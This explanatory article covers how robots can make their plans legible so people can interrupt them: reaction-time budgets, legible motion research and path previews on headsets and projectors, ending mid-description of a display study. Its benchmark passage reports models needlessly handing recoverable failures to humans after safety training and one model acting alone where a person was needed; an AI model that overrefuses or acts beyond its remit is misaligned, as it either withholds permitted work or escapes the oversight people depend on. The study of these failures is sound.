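# Making a robot's plan legible before it acts, so that a person can interrupt it

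## What does a person need in order to stop a robot in time?

A robot's mistake can break something or hurt someone before anybody corrects it. One form of oversight therefore shows a person the robot's next action while there is still time to prevent it. This requires a legible plan, one presented so that the person can tell what the robot is about to do, and a means of interruption, which lets the person pause, stop or redirect the robot. Emergency-stop buttons have existed for decades, but legible plans are harder to provide, particularly now that many robots run on neural networks that output a stream of joint positions.

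Suppose the owner of a robot arm mounted beside a kitchen table asks it to put away a plastic cup, and the arm starts toward a full wine glass next to the cup. The owner needs some signal of the robot's plan, such as the direction of its hand, a line on a screen, or a spoken sentence. The owner then has to notice the signal, judge that the arm is heading for the glass and not taking an odd route to the cup, and press stop. Then the arm has to come to rest before it hits the glass. If any step in this oversight loop fails, the arm knocks the glass over. A perfect display would ensure only that the owner understands the plan. The robot must also follow the plan it has shown, and the owner must be able to act in time.

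### What there is to reveal

"Plan" can mean several things. A task plan is the sequence of steps a robot is set to take, such as "pick up cup, move to sink". A trajectory is the path of the robot's body or hand through space over time. If the robot's software computes these before the robot moves, a designer can show either one on a screen.

Many newer robots instead run a policy, a rule (often a neural network) that turns what the robot senses into actions. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. In nearly all of this work, according to Zhang and Deng (2026) in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, those actions are positions, either angles for the joints or a pose for the hand. Fast motor controllers then turn each position into force. Few owners could tell from a list of joint angles that the robot's next movement involves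 a wine glass.

VLAs commonly output these positions in action chunks, short blocks of future actions produced at once, because they run too slowly to compute each position separately. Zhang and Deng report that one pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 ms, while the joint controllers need a new target at least every 20 ms. The policy therefore computes 0.5 to 2 s of movement from a single observation, and the robot works through that chunk while the policy prepares the next. The policy can't adjust the actions being executed in response to new observations, so if somebody moves the cup halfway through, the motor controllers keep holding the commanded positions even if they no longer make sense. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, the number of actions the policy generates from one observation, from the execution horizon, the number the robot carries out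 before planning again. Designers can shorten the execution horizon, which can make the robot respond better to changes but requires more computation and creates more joins between chunks.

Chunk length also limits how much of the robot's path a screen can show, because a policy that outputs only chunks has no path to display beyond the end of the current one. At 0.5 m/s, the hand travels a metre in a 2 s chunk and 25 cm in a 0.5 s chunk. A screen showing the longer chunk might therefore show the hand reaching the glass, while the shorter chunk might show only the start of the movement.

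A robot can show its goal (this object), its steps (grasp, lift, carry), its path, or its reasons, and each exposes different mistakes. Suppose the robot has mistaken the glass for the cup. A caption reading "putting away the cup" would look correct to the owner, but a highlight on the glass, or a path ending at it, would reveal the mistake. Even with the right goal and steps, the arm could still hit a vase with its elbow, which only the path would show.

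### The time budget

Whether a stop succeeds comes down to a subtraction:

**margin = warning time − (noticing + judging + pressing + stopping)**

Warning time runs from the first sign the person could have read to the moment of harm. Suppose a robot's hand starts 0.8 m from a glass and moves at 0.5 m/s, reaching it in 1.6 s. The owner needs 0.7 s to notice, 0.5 s to judge and 0.4 s to press the stop button, and the arm needs another 0.2 s to stop. The total is 1.8 s, so the owner presses the button just as the fingers reach the glass, and the arm stops 0.2 s too late. If a screen had shown the path 2 s before the arm moved, the same owner would have had 1.8 s to spare.

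| Illustrative case | Warning time | Response time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s, no preview | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | −0.2 s |
| 0.5 m/s, path shown 2 s before motion | 3.6 s | 1.8 s | +1.8 s |
| Same preview, but the owner looks up only when the arm moves | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | −0.2 s |
| 0.25 m/s, no preview | 3.2 s | 1.8 s | +1.4 s |

Slowing the arm, as in the last row, is an old remedy. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) describes a pilot experiment with nine men in which the distance the arm travelled before an emergency button stopped it rose linearly with the arm's speed. This would be expected if people take about as long to respond to a fast arm as to a slow one. The paper also estimated the time to press the button with Fitts' law, under which the time to hit a target grows with the logarithm of its distance divided by its size, so a large button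 close to the hand saves a fraction of a second. The paper describes the safety interpretation as difficult, and nine men is a small sample. In *A study of human performance*, Beauchamp (1989) recommended a top speed of 17 cm/s, instead of the 25 cm/s in the American standard, for work near industrial robots without dead-man switches (which halt the machine when the operator lets go). He assumed that people keep their eyes at least 20 to 30 cm from the arm and used a regression model to predict how far it would overrun.

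Stopping time depends on the machine and on how the stop works. For the UR3, a small industrial arm, *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) uses 400 ms as the reference when the stop cuts the power, and reports shorter times when a control loop holds the arm in place. If the robot in the kitchen example took 0.4 s to stop instead of 0.2 s, it would stop 0.4 s too late.

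The human terms vary much more. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), a case study with five people, found that faces reacted on average 0.02 s before the coded start of the robot's error. The standard deviation was 2.21 s, which is longer than the whole response time in the example. After reacting facially, a person would still need time to press a button.

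Judging can take longest of all, because people often wait on purpose. One participant in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 s before stepping in, since it sometimes worked its own way out. For a stuck robot that is a sensible rule. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, build such waiting into a model. Their supervisor keeps a running total of the robot's recent errors and takes over at time *t* only when the total passes a threshold α:

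$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

Here *c\** is the cost the supervisor privately assigns to action *a* in situation *s*, and *w* is how far back the supervisor counts these costs. α is low for a focused supervisor and high for a distracted one, who responds only to critical errors or not at all. Trust in an improving robot also raises α. The formula is an assumption about people, but it fits what happened during data collection in simulation fairly well. Some experts did not react in time. Others saw a mistake developing slowly and may have waited to see whether the system would recover, and in some cases the expert took control too late to prevent a crash. An earlier warning helps a supervisor who behaves this way only if it also makes the error look serious sooner.

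### Why movement is harder to take back than text

If a chatbot writes a bad paragraph, a person can delete it with little harm done, as long as no other software has acted on it. A robot's output is a physical action, which affects the world as it happens. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI (learned systems that sense and act through a physical body), Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this difference to the loop between action and environment, where physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anyone corrects it. They also treat the ability to recover as a separate safety property, because physical actions are typically irreversible. Pressing a stop button halts a robot's arm but doesn't undo what the arm has already done, such as spilling a glass of wine.

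While the owner hesitates over the arm's route, the hand moves another 5 cm every tenth of a second. The robot may not pause between chunks of actions, either. In the asynchronous set-up in *When to Switch* (2026), the robot keeps executing its current chunk while the policy computes the next, and pauses only if it runs out of actions before the computation finishes. Unless a designer has arranged otherwise, the robot therefore continues if the person says nothing.

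### Where mistakes enter

Much of the survey by Feng and colleagues concerns deliberate attacks, but they stress that accidental faults can spread in the same way, from perception through planning to control. Whether a visible plan would help depends on where the fault enters.

Errors can begin in perception, when the robot misses a pedestrian or misjudges what it can safely do with an object. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then an unsafe plan, then a dangerous action. The wine glass is an error of this sort, and a display that points at the physical object can expose it.

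A planner can also choose a bad action even when the robot perceives its surroundings perfectly. Feng and colleagues give the example of "clean the spill", an instruction a robot can follow safely only after working out what the substance is. They also warn that subgoals can each be reasonable but together violate a constraint or cause a side effect. A person who sees one step at a time could approve every one of them, so in this case the robot should show the whole task plan. Feng and colleagues ask for plans that human or automated monitors can inspect, and for robots that slow down, ask or call for supervision when uncertain. Whether people catch the errors when they inspect a plan is an empirical question that these design requirements don't answer.

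Control software, which converts the plan into motor commands, can cause harm even when the plan is harmless. Mechanical wear, heat, drifting parameters and missed control deadlines can all make a servo system unstable. Small delays in perception, planning or control can push a robot off course without activating its fail-safe mechanisms. A preview gives no warning of these faults because it shows only the intended path. The owner finds out when the arm moves, and again has 1.6 s or less to stop it.

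### Three arrangements of oversight

The most cautious arrangement is approval before action, in which the robot shows its plan and stays still until someone agrees. That person can take as long as they need to notice and judge a problem. Feng and colleagues recommend human approval for actions that are irreversible, forceful, privacy-sensitive or socially risky. Besides the delay, the weakness is that conditions can change after approval. For example, a child might reach across the table after the owner has approved a clear path to the cup. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) argues that a single check before execution is fundamentally insufficient because an action's outcome depends on the state of the world when it happens.

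A person who watches the robot and can interrupt it covers that case, and the full time budget applies here. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, calls this arrangement "human-gated" because the person decides when autonomous control stops, and notes that continuous human monitoring is costly. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the staffing from a series of workshops in which dancers improvised in contact with two robot arms. A team member held each arm's emergency stop and watched closely throughout. Once, an arm came surprisingly close to a table because the wrong prerecorded movement had been chosen, and the operator hit the stop.

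The remaining arrangement is for the robot to call a person when it needs one. Software called a runtime monitor watches the robot in the person's place and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. The monitor in *AutoIntervene* (2026) passes control to an operator after the policy fails and takes it back once the operator has recovered the situation. In one test, the experimenters lowered the target object so that the robot's usual grasp would miss, and the monitor caught every failure it should have across ten runs (a recall of 1.00). Ten runs of a packing task are weak evidence, and a call that comes after the failure is more useful when the mistake can be undone, as with a fumbled lid, than when it can't, as with a broken wine glass. The person who answers also has to work out what is going on, so the robot needs a safe way to wait.

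Knowing when to call a person is hard in itself. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on choosing among six responses to scenes in generated video, including recovering alone and escalating to a human. No real robot was involved. On sequences of frames, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 61.5% of decisions completely right and handed 22.2% of the recoverable failures to a human unnecessarily. An open-source model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, chose to recover alone in 84.9% of the cases that required a person. Safety training stopped a smaller model from attempting recovery where a human had to step in, but it also raised the model's needless handovers from 7.1% to 55.6% of recoverable cases.

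## How can a robot's movement reveal its goal?

The time budget for the kitchen arm counted the owner's warning from the arm's first movement. If the cup stands right beside the wine glass, the useful warning starts later, because the first part of the reach looks the same for both and even an owner who is watching closely can't tell which one the hand is heading for. A designer can make the goal clear sooner by changing the path of the hand, without adding a screen or a voice.

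Most later work on how a robot's movement can reveal its goal builds on Dragan and Srinivasa's (2014) *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They distinguish two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal from the motion quickly and confidently. They compare predictable motion to the usual scrawl people use in a diary, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting they use in a note that someone else has to read.

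An arm that reaches straight for the glass is predictable, but it tells the owner little while the cup is still a possible target. If the arm swings out to the far side of the glass first, the reach looks odd, but nobody would take it for a reach toward the cup. With only a glass on the table, the straight reach would be both predictable and legible. (The counterpart of predictable motion for a whole task plan is an explicable plan, one close to what the person's beliefs about the robot would lead them to expect.)

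Legible motion makes the robot's actual goal clear even when that goal is a mistake, which is what the owner needs. Unlike a caption, the motion always matches the robot's action because it is the action. But the robot may still change its goal halfway through the reach, and the basic theory assumes that it doesn't.

### The observer's guess as a formula

A motion planner needs numbers, so Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. They write this expectation as a cost function *C*, which assigns each trajectory ξ a number that is lower the more efficient the trajectory is. If people expect the hand to go directly to its target, *C* can simply be the length of the path. The most predictable trajectory to a goal is then the cheapest one, and predictability falls exponentially as cost rises:

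$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C[\xi])$$

Legibility takes more work. The observer has seen the hand move from its start *S* to its present position *Q* and has to weigh the candidate goals against each other. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal *G* is proportional to its prior probability *P(G)* times the probability of seeing this movement if *G* were the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa take the latter to be the share of all possible ways of reaching *G* that begin with the observed movement. They count each trajectory in proportion to exp(−*C*), so an inefficient path is possible but unlikely. Nobody can add up every possible trajectory, so they use an approximation in which the single cheapest path stands in for all of them. This gives

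$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-V_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

where *V_G(X)* is the cost of the cheapest path from *X* to *G*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching *G* by way of the observed movement with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes improbable if the movement so far would be a detour on the way to it.

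Suppose the cost is path length, which *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses. The hand starts at (0, 0), the glass stands at (1, 4) and the cup at (−1, 4), and the owner considers the two equally likely at first. Halfway along the straight line to the glass, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.06 units from the glass and 2.50 from the cup. The distance already covered is the same whichever object is the goal, and so is the direct distance from the start, so both cancel:

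$$P(\text{glass}) = \frac{e^{-2.06}}{e^{-2.06} + e^{-2.50}} \approx 0.61$$

Halfway through the reach, the owner can guess the goal only slightly better than chance. If the hand instead bows outward through (1.5, 2), it is still 2.06 units from the glass but 3.20 from the cup, and the probability that the glass is the goal rises to 0.76. If the hand travels to that point and on to the glass in two straight lines, it covers 4.56 units instead of 4.12, about 11% farther.

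| Position of the hand | Distance to glass | Distance to cup | P(glass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path, (0.25, 1) | 3.09 | 3.25 | 0.54 |
| Straight path, (0.5, 2) | 2.06 | 2.50 | 0.61 |
| Bowed path, (0.75, 1) | 3.01 | 3.47 | 0.61 |
| Bowed path, (1.5, 2) | 2.06 | 3.20 | 0.76 |

To score a whole trajectory, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal *G\** over the movement and give the early part more weight:

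$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

*T* is the duration of the movement, so certainty counts most near the start and not at all at the end. If the hand moves at constant speed, the straight path in the example scores about 0.58 and the bowed path about 0.64.

The ranking of the paths matters more than the exact probabilities, which depend on the unit of length. If each unit is 20 cm, switching to metres lowers the halfway probabilities to 0.52 and 0.56, even though the hand moves the same way. The scale therefore has to be fitted to real people's judgements.

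### How far to exaggerate

The planner begins with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. This optimisation produces exaggeration, one of the classic principles of animation, even though Dragan and Srinivasa didn't program it in.

Left alone, the planner overdoes it. In scenes with two goals, and with squared speed as the cost, Dragan and Srinivasa show that a slightly wider swing always scores higher, so the path can become arbitrarily strange. Real observers would stop comparing the two goals at some point and decide that the robot had broken down or was doing something else altogether. The remedy, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) introduced in *Generating Legible Motion*, is to cap the cost:

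$$C[\xi] \le \beta$$

They call the permitted set of trajectories a trust region, because the model of the observer can be trusted only inside it. In the worked example, β = 4.56 would be just large enough to allow the bowed path. Finding the right value of β requires experiments with people.

The best amount of exaggeration also depends on the scene. Objects that stand closer together call for a wider swing. If three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the straight path is the most legible, since a swing to either side would suggest a neighbour. In a simulated scene with an obstacle, the planner moved the path much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because this made it easier to tell which of two goals the robot was heading for. On a kitchen table, a movement that makes the goal clearer could therefore bring the arm nearer to a vase.

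### What viewers inferred from videos

For their first experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants watched slowed-down videos in which a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a person reached for one of two objects that stood close together. The experimenters cropped out the person's head so that the eyes wouldn't reveal the goal.

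Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the robot's goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible reaches and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while random guesses at random times would have averaged 2.5. The difference between legible and predictable reaches was statistically significant but small, explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

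The other participants drew the path they expected, watched a video, and rated how well the movement matched their drawing. Overall, the predictable path scored 0.8 points higher than the legible one on a seven-point scale, but HERB's legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as its predictable path. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people with no technical background how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One expected the large hand to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another thought the robot would move one joint at a time, and another that it would use the other object as a prop to push against. The cost function was based on people expecting a direct reach, which none of the five did.

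The second experiment varied β. Each participant watched the dot follow one of seven paths, ranging from the straight path to one with β = 320, and 297 of the 320 recruits gave usable answers. Every path with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight path, and average legibility was highest at β = 40. The effect was much larger than in the first experiment and explained about 20% of the variation. Dragan and Srinivasa had also expected legibility to fall again at high β, but it didn't fall significantly. This may be because individual scores at β = 320 were split, with people either answering almost at once or waiting until the very end.

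In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a reach and then guessed its goal. They were right more often, and more confident, at β = 40 than with the straight path or at β = 320. At β = 320 they were also much more likely to believe that the robot was going for neither object. A person with a stop button who believes this may think the arm has gone wrong and stop it on its way to the correct cup.

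The videos in the second experiment lasted 28 seconds so that differences in reaction time wouldn't affect the results. The kitchen arm completes its reach in under two seconds. These experiments therefore show what people can infer from a movement, but not whether they can do so in time to act. In a later study by the same group, people acted on the goal they thought the robot had, which is closer to real use. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), which reviews that study, legible motion made the interaction more fluent and gave people a stronger sense of collaboration.

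The formula did less well when other researchers tested it against human guesses. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) designed eight reaching movements by hand, filmed a real robot arm performing them, and stopped the videos at different points. They asked 640 people to name the target and compared the share of correct answers with ten published measures of legibility, including Dragan and Srinivasa's. Most of the correlations had a magnitude of around 0.5. Several were negative, apparently because those measures penalised long paths, while people guess better after seeing more of the path.

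Wallkotter and colleagues showed 102 people simulated reaches from three camera angles. The angle changed how often people guessed the goal correctly, but most of the legibility measures ignore where the observer is. Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with correct guesses because it favoured the straight reach, which people found harder to read. The simulation used only two trajectories, so this is weak evidence against the score in general. The effect of the angle is easier to believe, since a sideways swing is hard to see for someone looking along it. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans for several observers at once and represents what each can see as weighted regions of the room.

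### Passing a robot in a hallway

People who share a space with a robot are usually moving too, and often thinking about something else. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people share a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long with a wheeled robot. Each person walked back and forth to place stickers on an easel at either end, while the robot repeatedly drove in the opposite direction at 0.33 m/s.

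In a hallway, the robot's destination is hardly in doubt. What a walker needs to know is on which side the robot will pass. Goyal and colleagues therefore compared five ways of driving it:

- no signalling, with the robot only avoiding collisions
- signalling the destination, as in the original theory
- signalling a passing side chosen at random beforehand
- signalling a passing side that adapts to where the person seems to be heading
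- "social momentum", which exaggerates whichever passing side is already emerging between the two

To see how early each encounter was settled, the researchers predicted at every moment how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current velocity. They then measured how long before the closest approach this distance rose above 0.8 m and stayed there. A second group of 45 people did the same task while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions about it on a phone. This group encountered only three of the five strategies.

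| Strategy | Settled before closest approach | Same, distracted group | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence rating (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 2.35 s | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| Adaptive passing side | 1.16 s | 1.78 s | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| Fixed passing side | 1.22 s | not tested | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| No signalling | 0.28 s | 0.81 s | 0.14 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | not tested | 0.09 | 4.62 |

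(The last two columns are for the undistracted group.)

Robots that signalled their destination did no better than robots that signalled nothing. People who met the destination-signalling robot complained that it ignored where they were and took the same path as they did. When robots signalled which side they would pass on, the encounter was settled about a second earlier and people walked more smoothly. Some of this benefit may have arisen because these robots also did more of the avoiding. The convention of passing on one side explains less of it, since the robot with the fixed side broke that convention in about half of its encounters and still did better than the robots that didn't signal a side.

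Goyal and colleagues model distraction by dividing the cost in the goal probability by a number λ. As λ grows, the goals' probabilities become more equal. In the kitchen example, raising λ from 1 to 2 would lower the goal probability for the bowed path from 0.76 to 0.64. Goyal and colleagues expected legible motion to matter more to distracted people, but found no evidence that distraction changed its effect. Distracted walkers still settled encounters about 1 to 1.5 s earlier when the robot signalled than when it didn't, although they rated all three strategies about the same. They walked more slowly than undistracted walkers, so the two groups' times aren't directly comparable.

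Even undistracted people's answers did not differ significantly between strategies when they were asked whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going. The robot's movement seems to have guided how people walked without giving them an understanding they could report. That is enough for passing in a hallway, but a supervisor has a harder job, because stopping a robot at the right moment requires judging that its goal is wrong.

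### Correcting a robot by hand

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation much closer to interruption. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm and push it to the right place if it was going wrong. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for some people and 25% for others. Its movements were predictable, legible, or deliberately misleading, which made six conditions with ten people in each.

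Wang and colleagues expected legible motion to bring earlier and more accurate corrections, but they found no evidence of earlier corrections and no significant effect on accuracy. The robot's competence mattered much more. People missed 11% of the errors they should have corrected with the poor robot and 3% with the good one. But they also unnecessarily corrected 10% of the good robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2% of the poor robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

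People corrected the robot late in its movement, whether the motion was legible or predictable. With legible motion, they corrected the good robot when an average of 16% of its path remained, and the poor robot when only 4% remained. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. People may have waited because a shape in the wrong hole breaks nothing. Half of the robot's intended failures also ended on the bare workbench near the correct hole, and a movement that separates one hole from another does little to reveal a near miss. The study can't rule out a modest benefit, because it had only ten people per condition, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is few. But it does show that a clearer goal doesn't automatically lead people to intervene earlier.

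### When the robot guesses what the person wants

Legible motion has had better results in shared control, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps by moving toward the object it thinks the person wants. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use movement to reveal that guess. A whole planned trajectory is no use when the person may change direction at any moment, so they score each small action *a* separately:

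$$\mathcal{L}(a \mid s, \theta^*) = \log \pi_H(a \mid s, \theta^*) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^*} \pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$$

Here *s* is the current situation, θ\* is the goal the robot has inferred, and π_H is the probability that a person with a given goal would take that action. The score is high if the action fits the inferred goal much better than any other goal. The robot then chooses an action by weighing this score against progress toward the goal.

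Twenty people tried the method in a simulation with two targets in almost the same direction. Halfway through each attempt, the program paused and asked which target the robot had inferred. People answered correctly 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, which is close to chance, and 96% and 99% of the time with two strengths of legible assistance. Some found the stronger setting too assertive.

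In a test with a real robot arm and two boxes 8 cm apart, 15 people pushed the joystick 27% less when the assistance was legible. This suggests that they saw the robot had identified their goal and let it continue. Each reach took 12% longer, 11.1 s instead of 9.9 s.

These figures come from a favourable case, because the person in the study already had a target in mind and only had to recognise whether the robot shared it. The arm also moved at no more than 5 cm/s, a tenth of the speed of the kitchen arm. Liu and colleagues did not evaluate cases where the robot confidently infers the wrong target. They warn that such an error would be easier to see but harder to override, since the robot takes more control as its confidence rises.

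### Legible motion from learned policies

Dragan and Srinivasa's method is designed for a planner that computes a path by minimising an explicit objective function. For robots that run learned policies, researchers have begun to build the exaggeration into the training. Much of this work uses diffusion models, neural networks that produce a path by refining random noise step by step.

Legibility Diffuser, an early example, learned from demonstrations and steered its output toward the most legible ones. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) made legibility an adjustable setting, from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). One model generates a path at the requested setting, and another turns the path into robot actions.

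In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, the paths changed smoothly as the setting rose. At the top setting, the system roughly matched Legibility Diffuser on a measure of how well the path kept away from the other block. With the red block as the target in three dimensions, the system scored 3.88, Legibility Diffuser 3.85, and an ordinary diffusion policy 3.05. All the methods reached their targets every time.

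However, no people took part. The scores are calculated from the geometry of the path, and the comparison by Wallkotter and colleagues gives reason to doubt that such scores match what people infer. The designer also decides how much a bystander learns, because the same setting can hide a goal as easily as reveal it. Shi and colleagues suggest that ambiguity may be useful in adversarial situations.

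How much a robot should exaggerate its movements to show its goal depends on the scene. Where there is only one possible target, exaggerating every movement wastes time and may puzzle people who can see that there is only one. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises Legibility Diffuser for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are and for relying on hand-tuned weights.

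### What the robot has to know, and when the person finds out

Every version of the formula needs a model of what people expect, and the five answers about HERB show how hard that model is to get. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) also notes that human expectations are rarely available as an explicit cost function. It proposes estimating them from movements that people demonstrate and from the moments when people step in to correct a robot. A movement that people usually don't correct would then count as expected.

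Wang and colleagues' findings complicate this proposal. If people let a clumsy robot's errors pass more often than a competent robot's, a movement that nobody interrupts isn't necessarily one that people expected. The other route is to teach people what to expect. Dragan and Srinivasa report that practice with a robot helps when its movements come from a natural cost function, but much less when they don't. Even with the right cost function, the planner needs the optimal path to every goal from every position, which it can usually only approximate for a real arm with many joints and obstacles around it.

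The robot also needs a list of the goals the person thinks it might have. In the kitchen, the arm can bend away from the cup only if its software has registered the cup as a possible target. If the camera has missed the cup, the planner will treat the straight path as unambiguous, even though the owner still can't tell which object the arm is reaching for. Most of the tests with reaching arms used two to four targets. Liu and colleagues leave cluttered scenes and targets that lie one behind the other as open problems.

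The most basic limit on interruption is that the arm's motion gives no warning until the arm starts moving. If each unit in the worked example is 20 cm, the glass is a little over 0.8 m away. Assume the owner is already watching but decides to act only once the probability that the glass is the goal reaches 0.76. At 0.5 m/s, this leaves 0.33 s before contact with the straight reach and 0.82 s with the bowed reach. Judging, pressing and stopping take 1.1 s in total, so the arm knocks the glass over either way. At 0.25 m/s, the bowed reach leaves 1.65 s, which is enough to save the glass, but the straight reach leaves only 0.66 s. Legible motion can therefore give the owner time to stop a slow arm that would otherwise give too little warning. With a fast arm, the owner would need to see the path before the arm moves, for example on a display.

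## How can a planned path be shown before the robot moves?

A preview shows the intended trajectory or its expected result before the robot moves. A conventional motion planner has already computed the whole trajectory by then, so the display software only has to turn a list of joint angles into a picture and put it in the right place in the room.

### From joint angles to a line across the table

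The planner supplies an angle for every joint at every moment. The software first works out where those angles put the arm, a calculation known as forward kinematics. For a flat arm with two links of length *l*, a shoulder angle θ₁ and an elbow bend θ₂,

$$\text{elbow} = (l\cos\theta_1,\; l\sin\theta_1)$$

$$\text{hand} = \text{elbow} + (l\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2),\; l\sin(\theta_1+\theta_2))$$

With 40 cm links, θ₁ = 60° and θ₂ = −30°, the elbow is at (20, 35) cm and the hand at (55, 55) cm. A real arm has six or seven joints and moves in three dimensions, but its position is calculated on the same principle. Repeating the calculation for each moment of the planned motion gives the path of the hand and every other part of the arm.

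The designer then chooses how much of the arm to draw. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) drew the whole arm in a sequence of future poses. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew only the paths of the two gripper tips, and the gap between the paths shows whether the gripper is open or closed. Two thin lines hide less of the table, but the kitchen owner couldn't tell from them that the elbow is about to hit a vase.

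The calculated positions are relative to the robot's base, while a headset has to draw them relative to the wearer's eyes, which keep moving. The robot and the headset therefore need a common landmark, usually a printed marker that the headset's camera recognises. The software converts each point *p* on the path in two steps:

$$p_{\text{headset}} = T_{\text{headset}\leftarrow\text{marker}}\; T_{\text{marker}\leftarrow\text{robot}}\; p_{\text{robot}}$$

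Each *T* is a matrix that rotates and shifts coordinates from one frame to another. The conversion from robot to marker stays fixed as long as the robot's map does. Gu, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) measured it by hand in *Seeing Thru Walls*. The conversion from marker to headset changes whenever the wearer moves, so the headset keeps updating it by tracking its own position.

Finally, the designer decides what sets the arm in motion. The arm can wait indefinitely for approval, start after a countdown unless someone objects, or move without pausing while the display keeps showing the next second or so of its path. With a countdown, an owner who is looking elsewhere has in effect agreed. In the kitchen example, a 2 s preview left the owner 1.8 s to spare, but this assumes the owner noticed it promptly and needed only half a second to judge it.

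### Headsets, projectors, screens, lights and eyes

Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, reviewed 77 papers and counted 172 separate signals used to announce a robot's movements. The robot, or a device attached to it, gave 114 of these signals. Another 50 came from something the person wore or held, and only eight came from displays placed in the surroundings.

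| Display | What it can reveal | Who can see it | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | Path in three dimensions, planned grasp, robots behind walls | The wearer | As far as the plan goes |
| Projector | Path or target area on a floor or table | Everyone nearby | As far as the lit surface reaches |
| Monitor or tablet | Path drawn in a flat picture | Anyone looking at the screen | As far as the plan goes |
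| Lights | That the robot is active, about to start or about to turn | Everyone who can see the robot | Usually the next change only |
| Gaze display | The object or place the robot is attending to | People facing the robot | Usually the next object |

Projection suits a room with several people in it, since nobody has to wear anything. However, objects can block the beam, and bright surroundings wash it out. An image projected on a table is also flat, so it can't show whether the arm will hit a wine glass or pass 30 cm above it. This matters less for a wheeled robot, which stays on the floor. Pascher and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found arrows projected on the floor easier to understand than flashing lights.

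A light that means "about to move" can attract attention, but it looks the same whether the arm is going for the cup or the glass. It could still be useful alongside a displayed path, because a preview helps only if the person looks at it. In another experiment that Pascher and colleagues describe, a vibrating bracelet shortened the time people took to notice that they were in a robot's way, and the bracelet combined with a headset worked better than either alone. A cue like that could help an owner who would otherwise look up only when the arm moved.

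Showing people a robot's next target does not guarantee that they will use the information. One research team put small screens on three bins to show which bin a robot would reach into next. According to Pascher and colleagues, the screens did not significantly reduce how often the person and the robot got in each other's way.

### Will the arm hit the blocks?

Rosen and colleagues tested whether people could judge a path from a preview. They asked 32 people to say whether a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, would hit any of the blocks standing on a table. Every participant judged the same 14 arm movements, in random order, with each of three interfaces:

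- With a Microsoft HoloLens headset, they saw the future arm poses drawn over the real table and could walk around to look from other angles. The real arm stayed still.
- With a monitor, they saw the same poses in a computer model, with the table and blocks drawn as a cloud of points from a depth camera. They changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. Again, the real arm stayed still.
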